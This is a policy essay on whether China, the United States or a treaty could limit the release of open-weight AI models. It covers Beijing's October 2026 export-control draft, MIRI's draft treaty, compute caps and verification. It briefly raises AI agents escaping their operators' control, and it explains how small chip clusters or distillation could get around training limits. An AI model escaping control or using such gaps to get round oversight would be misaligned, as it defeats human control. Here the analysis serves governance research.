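The Chinese government could stop the release of a Chinese model before anyone abroad has a copy, which neither Washington nor Brussels can do. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax are all based in China, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that officials there could prevent them from releasing weights, by legal or other means. So far, officials have mostly encouraged these companies to publish. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would cover the publication of the largest models' weights, but it promised to approve open releases automatically.

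### Why Beijing supports open release

Open weights help Chinese chipmakers fit their products to popular models. Sharma reports that eight of them had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their chips the day it came out. An earlier DeepSeek release used a number format that the company said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Nvidia's hold on the market depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers write for. A popular model that runs well on other chips weakens that hold.

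Beijing also gains influence abroad. According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) list prestige and the chance to undercut American developers' income as further benefits. The influence has limits. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

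The third motive is security. A ministry or bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the model, and may lose access at any time, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Chinese legal scholars point out that a domestic closed model solves the data and inspection problems, but users could still lose access. An organisation that holds the weights can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

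However, two of these motives don't require worldwide publication, since Moonshot could give its weights privately to Huawei's engineers or to the Chinese army. Only influence abroad depends on foreigners downloading the weights, so Beijing could restrict exports and still keep much of the domestic benefit. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support for open weights was not guaranteed to continue.

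Some people in the Chinese industry doubt that publishing model weights is dangerous at all. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few users have enough compute to threaten China with such large models, and that the only country with enough, the United States, has stronger models of its own. This understates the risk, because an attacker can rent by the hour a server large enough to run K3.

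### Two readings of Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). Several newspapers took this as an endorsement of open models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the Communist Party gains too many political advantages from open source to give it up.

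Webster reads the speech differently. The first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech ended with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014 and insist on having both. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

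Xi's wording was also vaguer than the headlines. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* traces his phrase, "open source and openness", to a 2017 plan that predates today's language models. In March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua used the phrase for chip designs. The chair of a meeting at the same conference issued a statement asking governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property, which leaves room for closed models.

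Webster is probably right about the text, but his reading is compatible with almost any policy. His account of what might make Beijing change its policy is easier to test. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the authorities already watch the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience, but a cyberattack or a biological scare might. Officials may also expect American developers, who are some months ahead, to encounter any new danger first, which would leave time to hold back the next Chinese release.

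In August Webster asked whether Beijing would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. It has since accepted at least one, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November and AISI found about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Webster had thought this possible, reasoning that greater capability alone may not alarm Beijing much because American spies could already get into Chinese systems and a criminal needs skill and money as well as a model.

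### Proposals, signals and rules

Before October, none of the signs of a coming restriction had legal force. In May, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment. Technology that relates to national security would generally stay closed.

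Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or help them find flaws in computer systems. The second test is very broad, since even Kimi K2.7, an older open model, found the vulnerabilities that led Washington to halt Fable 5.

Commerce Ministry officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over a month to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report described in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The limits would cover open and closed models, but *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) notes that they might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Officials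 also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. The Trivium China Podcast cites a Financial Times report that the talks also covered training data and the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips abroad.

Leaders of Chinese developers reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts could be true if the ministry was asking about future models and had spoken to only a few companies.

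In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained tiered governance to the general public. Cheung and Wang saw this as a sign that the idea was gaining support. They were right, because the ministry's explanation of its October draft, as published by the news site ifeng, describes the approach as management by tier and category.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal or measure | Who made it | Status |
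|---|---|---|---|
| May | Three tiers of control | Chen Bing | Scholar's proposal |
| 2026 | List of models that nobody may publish | Huang Li | Scholar's proposal |
| By early July | Talks on limiting foreign access | Commerce Ministry | Official signal |
| Late July | Public explanation of tiered governance | Yuyuan Tantian | State media |
| 16 October | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Commerce and science ministries | Draft, open to comment until 15 November |
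| 16 October | Registration before export | Commerce and science ministries | In force from that day |

### The October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the ministries added content-recommendation technology to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The October draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. These are the main entries that concern models, drawn from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), Xinhua, and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

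| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion weights, or in the world's top ten on public tests at the time of export | Licence |
| Models of any size trained on "important data" | Licence |
| Models trained on "core data" | Ban |
| Advanced agents, defined by measures such as handling 200 tools or running 60 agents at once | Licence |
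| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| AI-driven creation and alteration of malicious code | Ban |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's data security law and covers data bearing on national security and the main supports of the economy. "Important data" is the category below it.

The compute threshold is the same as in the American Diffusion Rule and would catch few Chinese models. A model with as many active weights as K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach it, more than ten times what DeepSeek used for R1's base model. The draft covers K3 because it has 2.8 trillion weights in total. A developer could stay under the limit on total weights by building a smaller model, but would still need a licence if that model ranked in the world's top ten. Because this test depends on rank, a model could leave the controlled group once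 ten better ones had appeared.

The Chinese draft differs from the Diffusion Rule mainly in how it treats publication. The Diffusion Rule excluded published weights altogether, while the Chinese draft excludes weights that are already public but counts publishing new ones as an export. Xinhua quotes the ministry as promising that open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the developer applies. The ministry also promised extra help with exports to other members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July.

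The draft does not cover hosted access, and neither did the American rule. A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners access to a restricted model on its own servers without a licence. It would need a licence to install the same model on a foreign bank's computers. The ministry promised automatic approval only for lower-risk cases, such as a company's own cloud abroad. Oddly, the draft would make it easier to give a model to the whole world than to a single customer, as the Diffusion Rule did.

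The ban on technology for creating malicious code could be much stricter, because a technology on the banned list can't get a licence, automatic or otherwise. The ministry says it worries that such technology could reach "non-state actors" and be used against critical systems. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes an obvious test case, a downloadable model that has written working attacks on Firefox. If the ministries counted general-purpose models with this ability, the ban would do for hacking roughly what Huang proposed. But they may mean only specialised attack tools, and they have not named any model that the catalogue would cover.

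### How long developers have had to wait

The registration duty took effect on 16 October, before the rest of the draft. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The duty therefore can't have delayed either company by more than six days. MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro nineteen days after the duty began, and there is no public sign that registration delayed the release.

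The duty matters mainly because officials could later use it to slow releases. Once the catalogue is final, they could do this by withdrawing the promise of automatic approval. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of models but "is making clear that it can". China's ordinary procedure for exporting restricted technology gives the authorities 30 working days to assess an application and another 15 to issue the licence, or about nine weeks in total. A review of that length would have roughly doubled K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind the closed frontier. However, the procedure assumes an export contract with a buyer, so it may not work for a model released to everyone.

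### Companies that close their models on their own

Chinese developers can also stop publishing weights for business reasons. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max were already closed when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 and of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is Alibaba's cloud business, since a customer who comes for a closed model may buy other services too.

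Startups gain more from publishing, but training costs keep rising, and a company that gives a model away may never recover them. Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist in May that their research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the Party newspaper People's Daily in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", the first to build an ecosystem and the second to protect national security.

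Alibaba then changed direction, announcing on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributes this to the speech, which seems plausible given the timing. Alibaba released the weights of the top version too, and followed Moonshot in asking companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. Charging hosts lets a developer earn money from a model it has published, which weakens the commercial case for keeping models closed.

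The October draft gives companies a slight incentive to keep their weights closed, since a company that sells only hosted access avoids both registration and licensing. At present that saves a few days at most, but it would save much more if officials began to review each release. One company's decision to close its models, for whatever reason, does little for safety while its rivals keep publishing weights. When Alibaba held back Qwen 3.7, users who wanted open weights could turn to GLM-5.2 and then K3.

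### Could two national limits work without a treaty?

China and the United States could limit open weights without an agreement if each restricted them for its own reasons. But neither government is tightening control over their publication. The White House left open weights out of its review, and Beijing offers automatic approval. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, describes both governments as tightening control over frontier AI, but this is true of chips and the best closed models, not of publication.

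China would have to limit its models first for the limits to make a difference, because on Raschka's figures an American limit alone would have changed nothing. China's government could also act faster, because an American licensing system would have to survive a free-speech challenge. But if Beijing went first, it would lose the foreign market to Amazon and other American developers, whose open models the US government wants the world to adopt. American threats don't help either, because the Chinese government will not want to look as if it is closing its models under pressure. In October its commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

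Both governments fear criminals with strong hacking tools, and each could easily see whether the other's companies were still publishing. Beijing could therefore pause releases for a few months and resume them if Washington did not follow. But a single release would permanently end the limit at that level of ability, and the two sides could then only try to limit the release of more capable models.

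Other countries would also have to be unable or unwilling to fill the gap. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" promote open AI. The French company Mistral published a model with 675 billion weights in December 2025, and South Korea's SK Telecom has built one with 519 billion. Japan has Sakana and several larger companies, and state-backed institutes in the United Arab Emirates have published models since 2023. None of these developers' models had overtaken K3.1 Pro by early December.

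Many developers outside the United States and China also depend on the two countries' open-weight models. The Emirati model K2 Think started from Qwen, as did a model that Rio de Janeiro released in June, and Sharma reports that the main Southeast Asian models use a mix of American and Chinese base models. If both countries stopped publishing, these developers would get no new base models, but they could keep improving K3.1 Pro indefinitely.

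As a rough estimate, using the growth rates assumed earlier for chip controls, a developer with a fiftieth of the leader's compute would be about 19 months behind in ability, or 16 if it could also distil the leader's model. The true lag might be shorter, since the same method overstates how far the best Chinese developers trail. Even so, a joint limit could plausibly keep the strongest open models a year or more behind the closed frontier, compared with about three months now.

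Just Security doubts that controls can succeed when developers all over the world release and adapt open models. Adaptation is indeed widespread, since it needs little compute, but only a few companies can train a new model near the frontier. Anyone else would need a great many chips to do so. A wealthy Gulf state is a likely candidate, and it would probably buy the chips from American companies, so the US government could make a promise not to publish the weights a condition of the sale.

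## A draft treaty and what an agreement would have to cover

If China and the United States each restrained their open-weight developers for their own reasons, either could change course without notice. A treaty could make that slower and harder, and it could bring in other states whose developers might otherwise take their place. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has fifteen articles with commentary and aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

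None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles covers the publication of weights. But a limit on open weights would need many of the same mechanisms, which the MIRI team worked out in detail, including how many chips a private person may keep.

### Parties, training limits and chips

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit more members. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, and either government could veto its decisions. Other states could join, but the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

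Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join the treaty eventually. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The central rule limits the number of operations in a training run.

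| Operations in the run | Training a new model | Further training of a model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Illegal |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal | Illegal |

DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have been illegal under the draft treaty, since training them took about 4×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ operations by the team's figures. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, took about 7×10²³ and would have needed approval. Approval requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be at the site and consent in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an official list. The technical body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, for example in medicine or self-driving cars.

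Anyone whose connected chips are together faster than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility, though the owner could still use them remotely. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² operations in about a week, so the owner of a small private cluster could easily evade the approval rule. Breaking the ban would take much longer, because the same chips need two years to do 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. An appendix allows two years for finding the smallest of these, which is probably more realistic.

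At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check whether operators were training models or only running them. Other inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the computing operations they are allowed. Banned topics could include cheaper ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

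A party that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the inspected state would have to accept the inspectors. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. In practice, the draft depends on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to detect cheating in those two countries. The parties would offer whistleblowers asylum.

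Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that stayed out. Given credible evidence that any state was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. In theory, one company's oversized training run could therefore expose its country to attack, although any force would have to be necessary and proportionate.

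### What the draft does about open weights

The commentary on the training limits says that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using" weights that developers have already released. A person who has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep and run it, and only large-scale further training would be illegal.

Developers could also publish new models, though the cap would keep these small by today's standards. Inspectors might approve a training run only if the developer promised to keep the weights private, but the draft does not require this condition.

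A bigger gap is that the training limits don't restrict the release of closed models that already exist. Anthropic could publish the weights of Claude Mythos 5 the day after the agreement took effect without breaking any of those limits. A lawyer might argue that this violated the general duty not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but a treaty meant to limit open weights should not depend on that argument.

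The gap exists because Scher and colleagues concentrated on training. They judged in 2025 that running that summer's models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. They also warn that once a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control its use too. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be that dangerous, but its weights are already public. Among its preparatory steps, the team does suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights, but only for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

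### Which models and which states

The draft defines the models it covers by training operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The team would have preferred to limit abilities directly. A rule on release could do so, since the model is finished by then and testers can try it without its safeguards. For example, the parties might forbid releasing any model that completes a certain simulated break-in. They would have to agree on the tests and keep them secret enough that developers couldn't prepare for them. They would also need a rule for models whose dangerous abilities are discovered only after release. The draft creates a body that can test new models, but its results serve only to adjust the agreement's limits.

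Every state with a developer able to train such a model would have to take part. The draft starts with the two most important states and keeps the others behind by controlling chips. Chip controls might hold back a newcomer, but France and South Korea have companies that already own chips and publish large models, so an open-weights agreement would need both governments to sign early.

### Existing weights, distillation and theft

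The limit on further training would stop someone from turning an old open model into a much better one, but it would still allow smaller changes. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so by the 6 × N × D formula, 10²² operations would be enough to train it on about 16 billion more tokens. That is far more than anyone needs to remove a model's safeguards, and nobody would have to approve it. The definitions also leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. If they don't, the owner of 16 H100s could train K3 on another 16 billion tokens every week.

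The draft has no rule on distillation. Its limits count the operations that change a model's weights, but not those another model uses to produce the training data. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude came to perhaps 130 billion tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens would take about 8×10²² operations, which is within the limit for old models. However, inspectors would have to approve the run, and the technical body could leave distillation off its list of permitted techniques. An agreement on open weights should probably explicitly prohibit distillation, at least from models too dangerous to publish.

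A limit on publication would make closed weights more valuable to thieves, so it would also need minimum security standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND and reports that no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. He proposes stricter standards as models become more capable. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from taking data out of training sites and recommends better security in general terms, but sets no standard for developers. It also lets the technical body demand copies of new models, and those copies could be stolen too.

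### Hosting sites and published methods

Once weights are released or leaked, the sites that host them partly determine how many people get them. The draft puts no duties on Hugging Face, ModelScope or any other site. Such a duty would be simple to add, because the draft already forbids parties to host, fund, teach or publish banned research, and a similar clause could cover banned weights. The clause would work best in the first hours after a leak. After that, people could share copies through file-sharing networks, which have no central site to shut down.

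The draft's restrictions on published methods go further than a limit on open weights would need to. Papers help developers elsewhere build substitutes, but banning such papers would do more damage to science than keeping some finished models private. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it. The courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. A new ban also could not withdraw the methods that DeepSeek and others have already published.

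### Chips, verification and penalties

Control of chips would also affect who can run the models already in circulation. K3's weights fill 1.6 terabytes, too much for 16 H100s, which have less than 1.3 terabytes of memory between them. But the draft measures a cluster by its speed, and 16 H200s are about as fast as 16 H100s and have about 2.2 terabytes of memory. A well-funded criminal group could therefore run K3 on its own machines without declaring them. To prevent this, the parties would have to limit memory as well, and even then people could use compressed copies. A group that rented chips at a declared site would have almost as much freedom, because inspectors would check that it was not training a model but would mostly not see what it was using K3 for.

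Limits on publishing weights should be easier to verify than limits on training, because nobody has to enter a data centre to notice a public release. A release that nobody admits to is harder to deal with. If the weights of a Chinese model turned up on a file-sharing network, investigators could probably tell whose model it was, but not whether someone had stolen it or the company had leaked it on purpose. The draft has no provision for this. A treaty could hold each state responsible for its developers' weights however they become public, which would give governments a strong reason to insist on good security.

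The draft's penalties range from extra monitoring and the surrender of chips to sanctions and force. They suit training runs, which take months and which other states can interrupt. Weights can be published in an afternoon, and bombing a data centre afterwards would not recall them, so penalties for publication have to work by deterrence. Losing future chips might deter a state that needs them, and the risk of forfeiting a large deposit if the weights get out might deter a company.

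### What other states would get

States that join the draft agreement may keep AI chips and go on running existing models. Because the draft stops everyone from building better models, no member would fall behind the others. A limit on publication alone would be less fair. American and Chinese companies could keep improving their closed models, while a ministry in Malaysia that had built its services on open weights would get no new open-weight models.

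In return, such a country would most obviously want guaranteed access to closed models at a fair price. After the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 in June, it might reasonably doubt a guarantee that depended on the US government's goodwill. Commey's idea of placing weights on vetted organisations' own machines would be more reassuring, but each extra copy would add to the risk of theft. Belfield suggests an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy as well as inspecting for weapons. The MIRI draft mentions shared resources in an appendix but doesn't specify who would pay for them or who could use them.

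### How a compute cap loses its force

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds a year, a threefold gain in efficiency. If the gain were sixfold, a training run at the cap after two years would achieve as much as a run 36 times (6 × 6) as large on the first day.

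| Years since the cap took effect | Worth of a run at the cap, threefold gains | Worth of a run at the cap, sixfold gains | Time for 16 H100s to match a first-day run at the cap, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 months |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 3 days |

To keep models at the same level for two years in the sixfold case, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3×10²² operations, and the number of undeclared chips a person may own from 16 to less than half of one. The draft therefore bans research and lets the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, subject to the Council's approval within thirty days. A single discovery could still make the limits too loose. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

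The gains may be smaller for models trained under a low cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, rates of improvement measured at the frontier would overstate how quickly a cap of 10²⁴ erodes.

In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of how its models had improved and stated that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the statement as adding that many used "considerably less" and notes that the count includes all stages of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, credits the figure to a post by another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish,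 and reports that the models below 10²⁶ include some that advanced the frontier. The 10²⁶ threshold in the American rule of 2025 and in China's October draft would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models.

MIRI's cap is a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴ operations, so it would have covered any Claude model trained with more than that. But if research continued despite the ban, developers could train the equivalent of a 10²⁶ model under the cap after about 2.6 years if training efficiency improved sixfold each year, or 4.2 years if it improved threefold. They could match a model that had used a fifth as much compute after 1.7 years at the sixfold rate. If inspectors approved the training, the draft would let a developer train such an equivalent and publish its weights.

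Cheating would become easier too. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and 3,200 could do it in a year. The team thinks intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but is unsure about one with 1,000. After a year of sixfold gains, about 530 chips would be enough for the year-long run. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One reply to the post points out that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that the important figure is the compute that dangerous abilities require. That is a fair correction, but at these rates of progress it probably delays the problem by a year or so.

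Two other measures might stay useful for longer. The first is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based on this measure. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better training methods lower the loss, so such a limit would not weaken as methods improve, as a compute cap does. However, it ignores the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems, and much of their hacking ability presumably comes from that stage.

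*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable, with auditors checking how the companies divide their compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They see the limit as a stopgap until governments adopt something like MIRI's agreement. The limit would also slow the efficiency gains that make compute caps less effective over time, but only at participating companies.

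### How such agreements end

The MIRI draft has no end date. A state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members may still use force against it afterwards. The United States and China both seem very unlikely to accept those terms, or to be able to enforce them on each other.

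*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the terms for ending eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None of the agreements set out the conditions under which the parties would no longer need it. Their terms dealt mostly with states that wanted to leave early. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

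Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps training compute. During the term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. A fixed term is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but its expiry is little indication of whether the danger has passed. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also use the last year to prepare for it.

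A member could leave earlier on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the case of an outsider that acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that saw an outsider building one could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

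Construction times matter less for open weights. A developer that has kept its models private for three years still has them, and could publish them all on the day its government's notice expires. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up its chips, but weights are far easier to keep. Four months' notice would give defenders some warning, though at the pace of Project Glasswing most volunteer projects would not be ready. An agreement could make its own end less disruptive by letting developers release models one at a time, each after tests showed that defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit, so that fewer unreleased models built up.

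### Cheating, lost benefits and power

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that states cheat on such treaties when their security is at stake, and that authoritarian states would never consider themselves bound. They say inspectors can police nuclear weapons because the ingredients are scarce and bulky, whereas checking AI models would require deep access to code and data, which neither companies nor governments would grant.

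Scher and colleagues would monitor chips instead, which are scarce. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But this only partly answers the objection, because the draft also requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. Chinese officials would see American methods, and vice versa. A rule that covered only publication would avoid most of this, since testers need the finished model but not the code and data used to train it.

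McBride and Thierer also think a treaty would cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. The MIRI team accepts that its agreement would do so, but thinks avoiding extinction is worth the loss. Readers who think extinction is much less likely than the team does have little reason to agree. In open-weight models, however, China has the lead and would give up more than the United States, including its influence in countries that build on its models. An American negotiator should expect China to ask for something in exchange, probably chips.

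The draft treaty would also deprive everyone of the benefits of better AI, including medical ones, for as long as it was in force. The paper proposing it argues that people could keep using today's models and that work on specialised systems could continue. Under a limit on open weights alone, people would still get better models, but only through a company, which would not help a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data abroad.

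The danger of concentrated power seems to me the hardest of these objections to answer when defending an open-weights agreement. The MIRI draft would gather chips in a few places, track researchers and give two governments a veto over everyone else's training. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, control of a superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people, which would be far worse. That argument supports a halt for everyone. It would not apply if governments stopped only the publication of weights, because the companies with the best closed models would carry on with fewer competitors.

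### A chip-controlling club or universal membership

Belfield proposes starting with a much smaller group. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that control the supply of advanced chips would sell them only to states that regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard. The group would need little more than the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the group for long.

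The plan would build on existing national chip controls. Six large companies would first report who owns which chips, auditors would then spot-check the records, and chips might later contain hardware that confirms their location or stops them working without permission. Under the standard, regulators could eventually block the release of a dangerous model. This would give the club a way to control the release of open weights, which the MIRI draft lacks.

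Belfield expects that the club would probably have to do without China, which leads in open weights, so it would have the least effect on the country whose releases matter most. In principle the club could offer China chips in return for restraint, and Belfield notes that his plan gives excluded states a way back in. But Beijing has been steering its developers away from the H200 chip, so the offer may be worth less to it each year. Belfield also accepts that the case for his plan would weaken if better methods greatly reduced the need for chips, and judging by Anthropic's figures, this seems to be happening.

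An open-weights agreement would have to include every state able to train the models it covers, because a single holdout could publish weights for everyone to copy. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three are thought to have nuclear weapons. However, a country can build a bomb without giving copies to everyone else. An open-weights agreement would therefore need both the United States and China from the start, with a chip club to hold back newcomers. Waiting for universal membership would take much longer, and countries with no frontier developer couldn't break the limit by training a model, although they could host files leaked from elsewhere. These countries could join later to help take down leaked copies.

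## US-China talks in 2026 and proposals for a narrower agreement

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government has announced a limit on model releases. That summer, others made two proposals much narrower than the MIRI draft treaty: shared norms for open-weight models, and compulsory tests for every capable model before release.

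### Three summits

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed that their officials would talk further about governing AI. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June, cited American media reports of three AI topics on the summit's agenda: autonomous weapons, unexpected behaviour by AI systems, and the misuse of open-source tools by "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The two governments had not confirmed the list.

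Officials discussed AI again in September, during trade negotiations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke for the American side, wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape their operators' control.

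After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced the same two things but called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, and neither passage mentions open weights or places any duty on developers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted a Chinese analyst who saw its working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more stable.

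Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and discuss how to keep humans in control. Exchanging practices would not commit either side to using them. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

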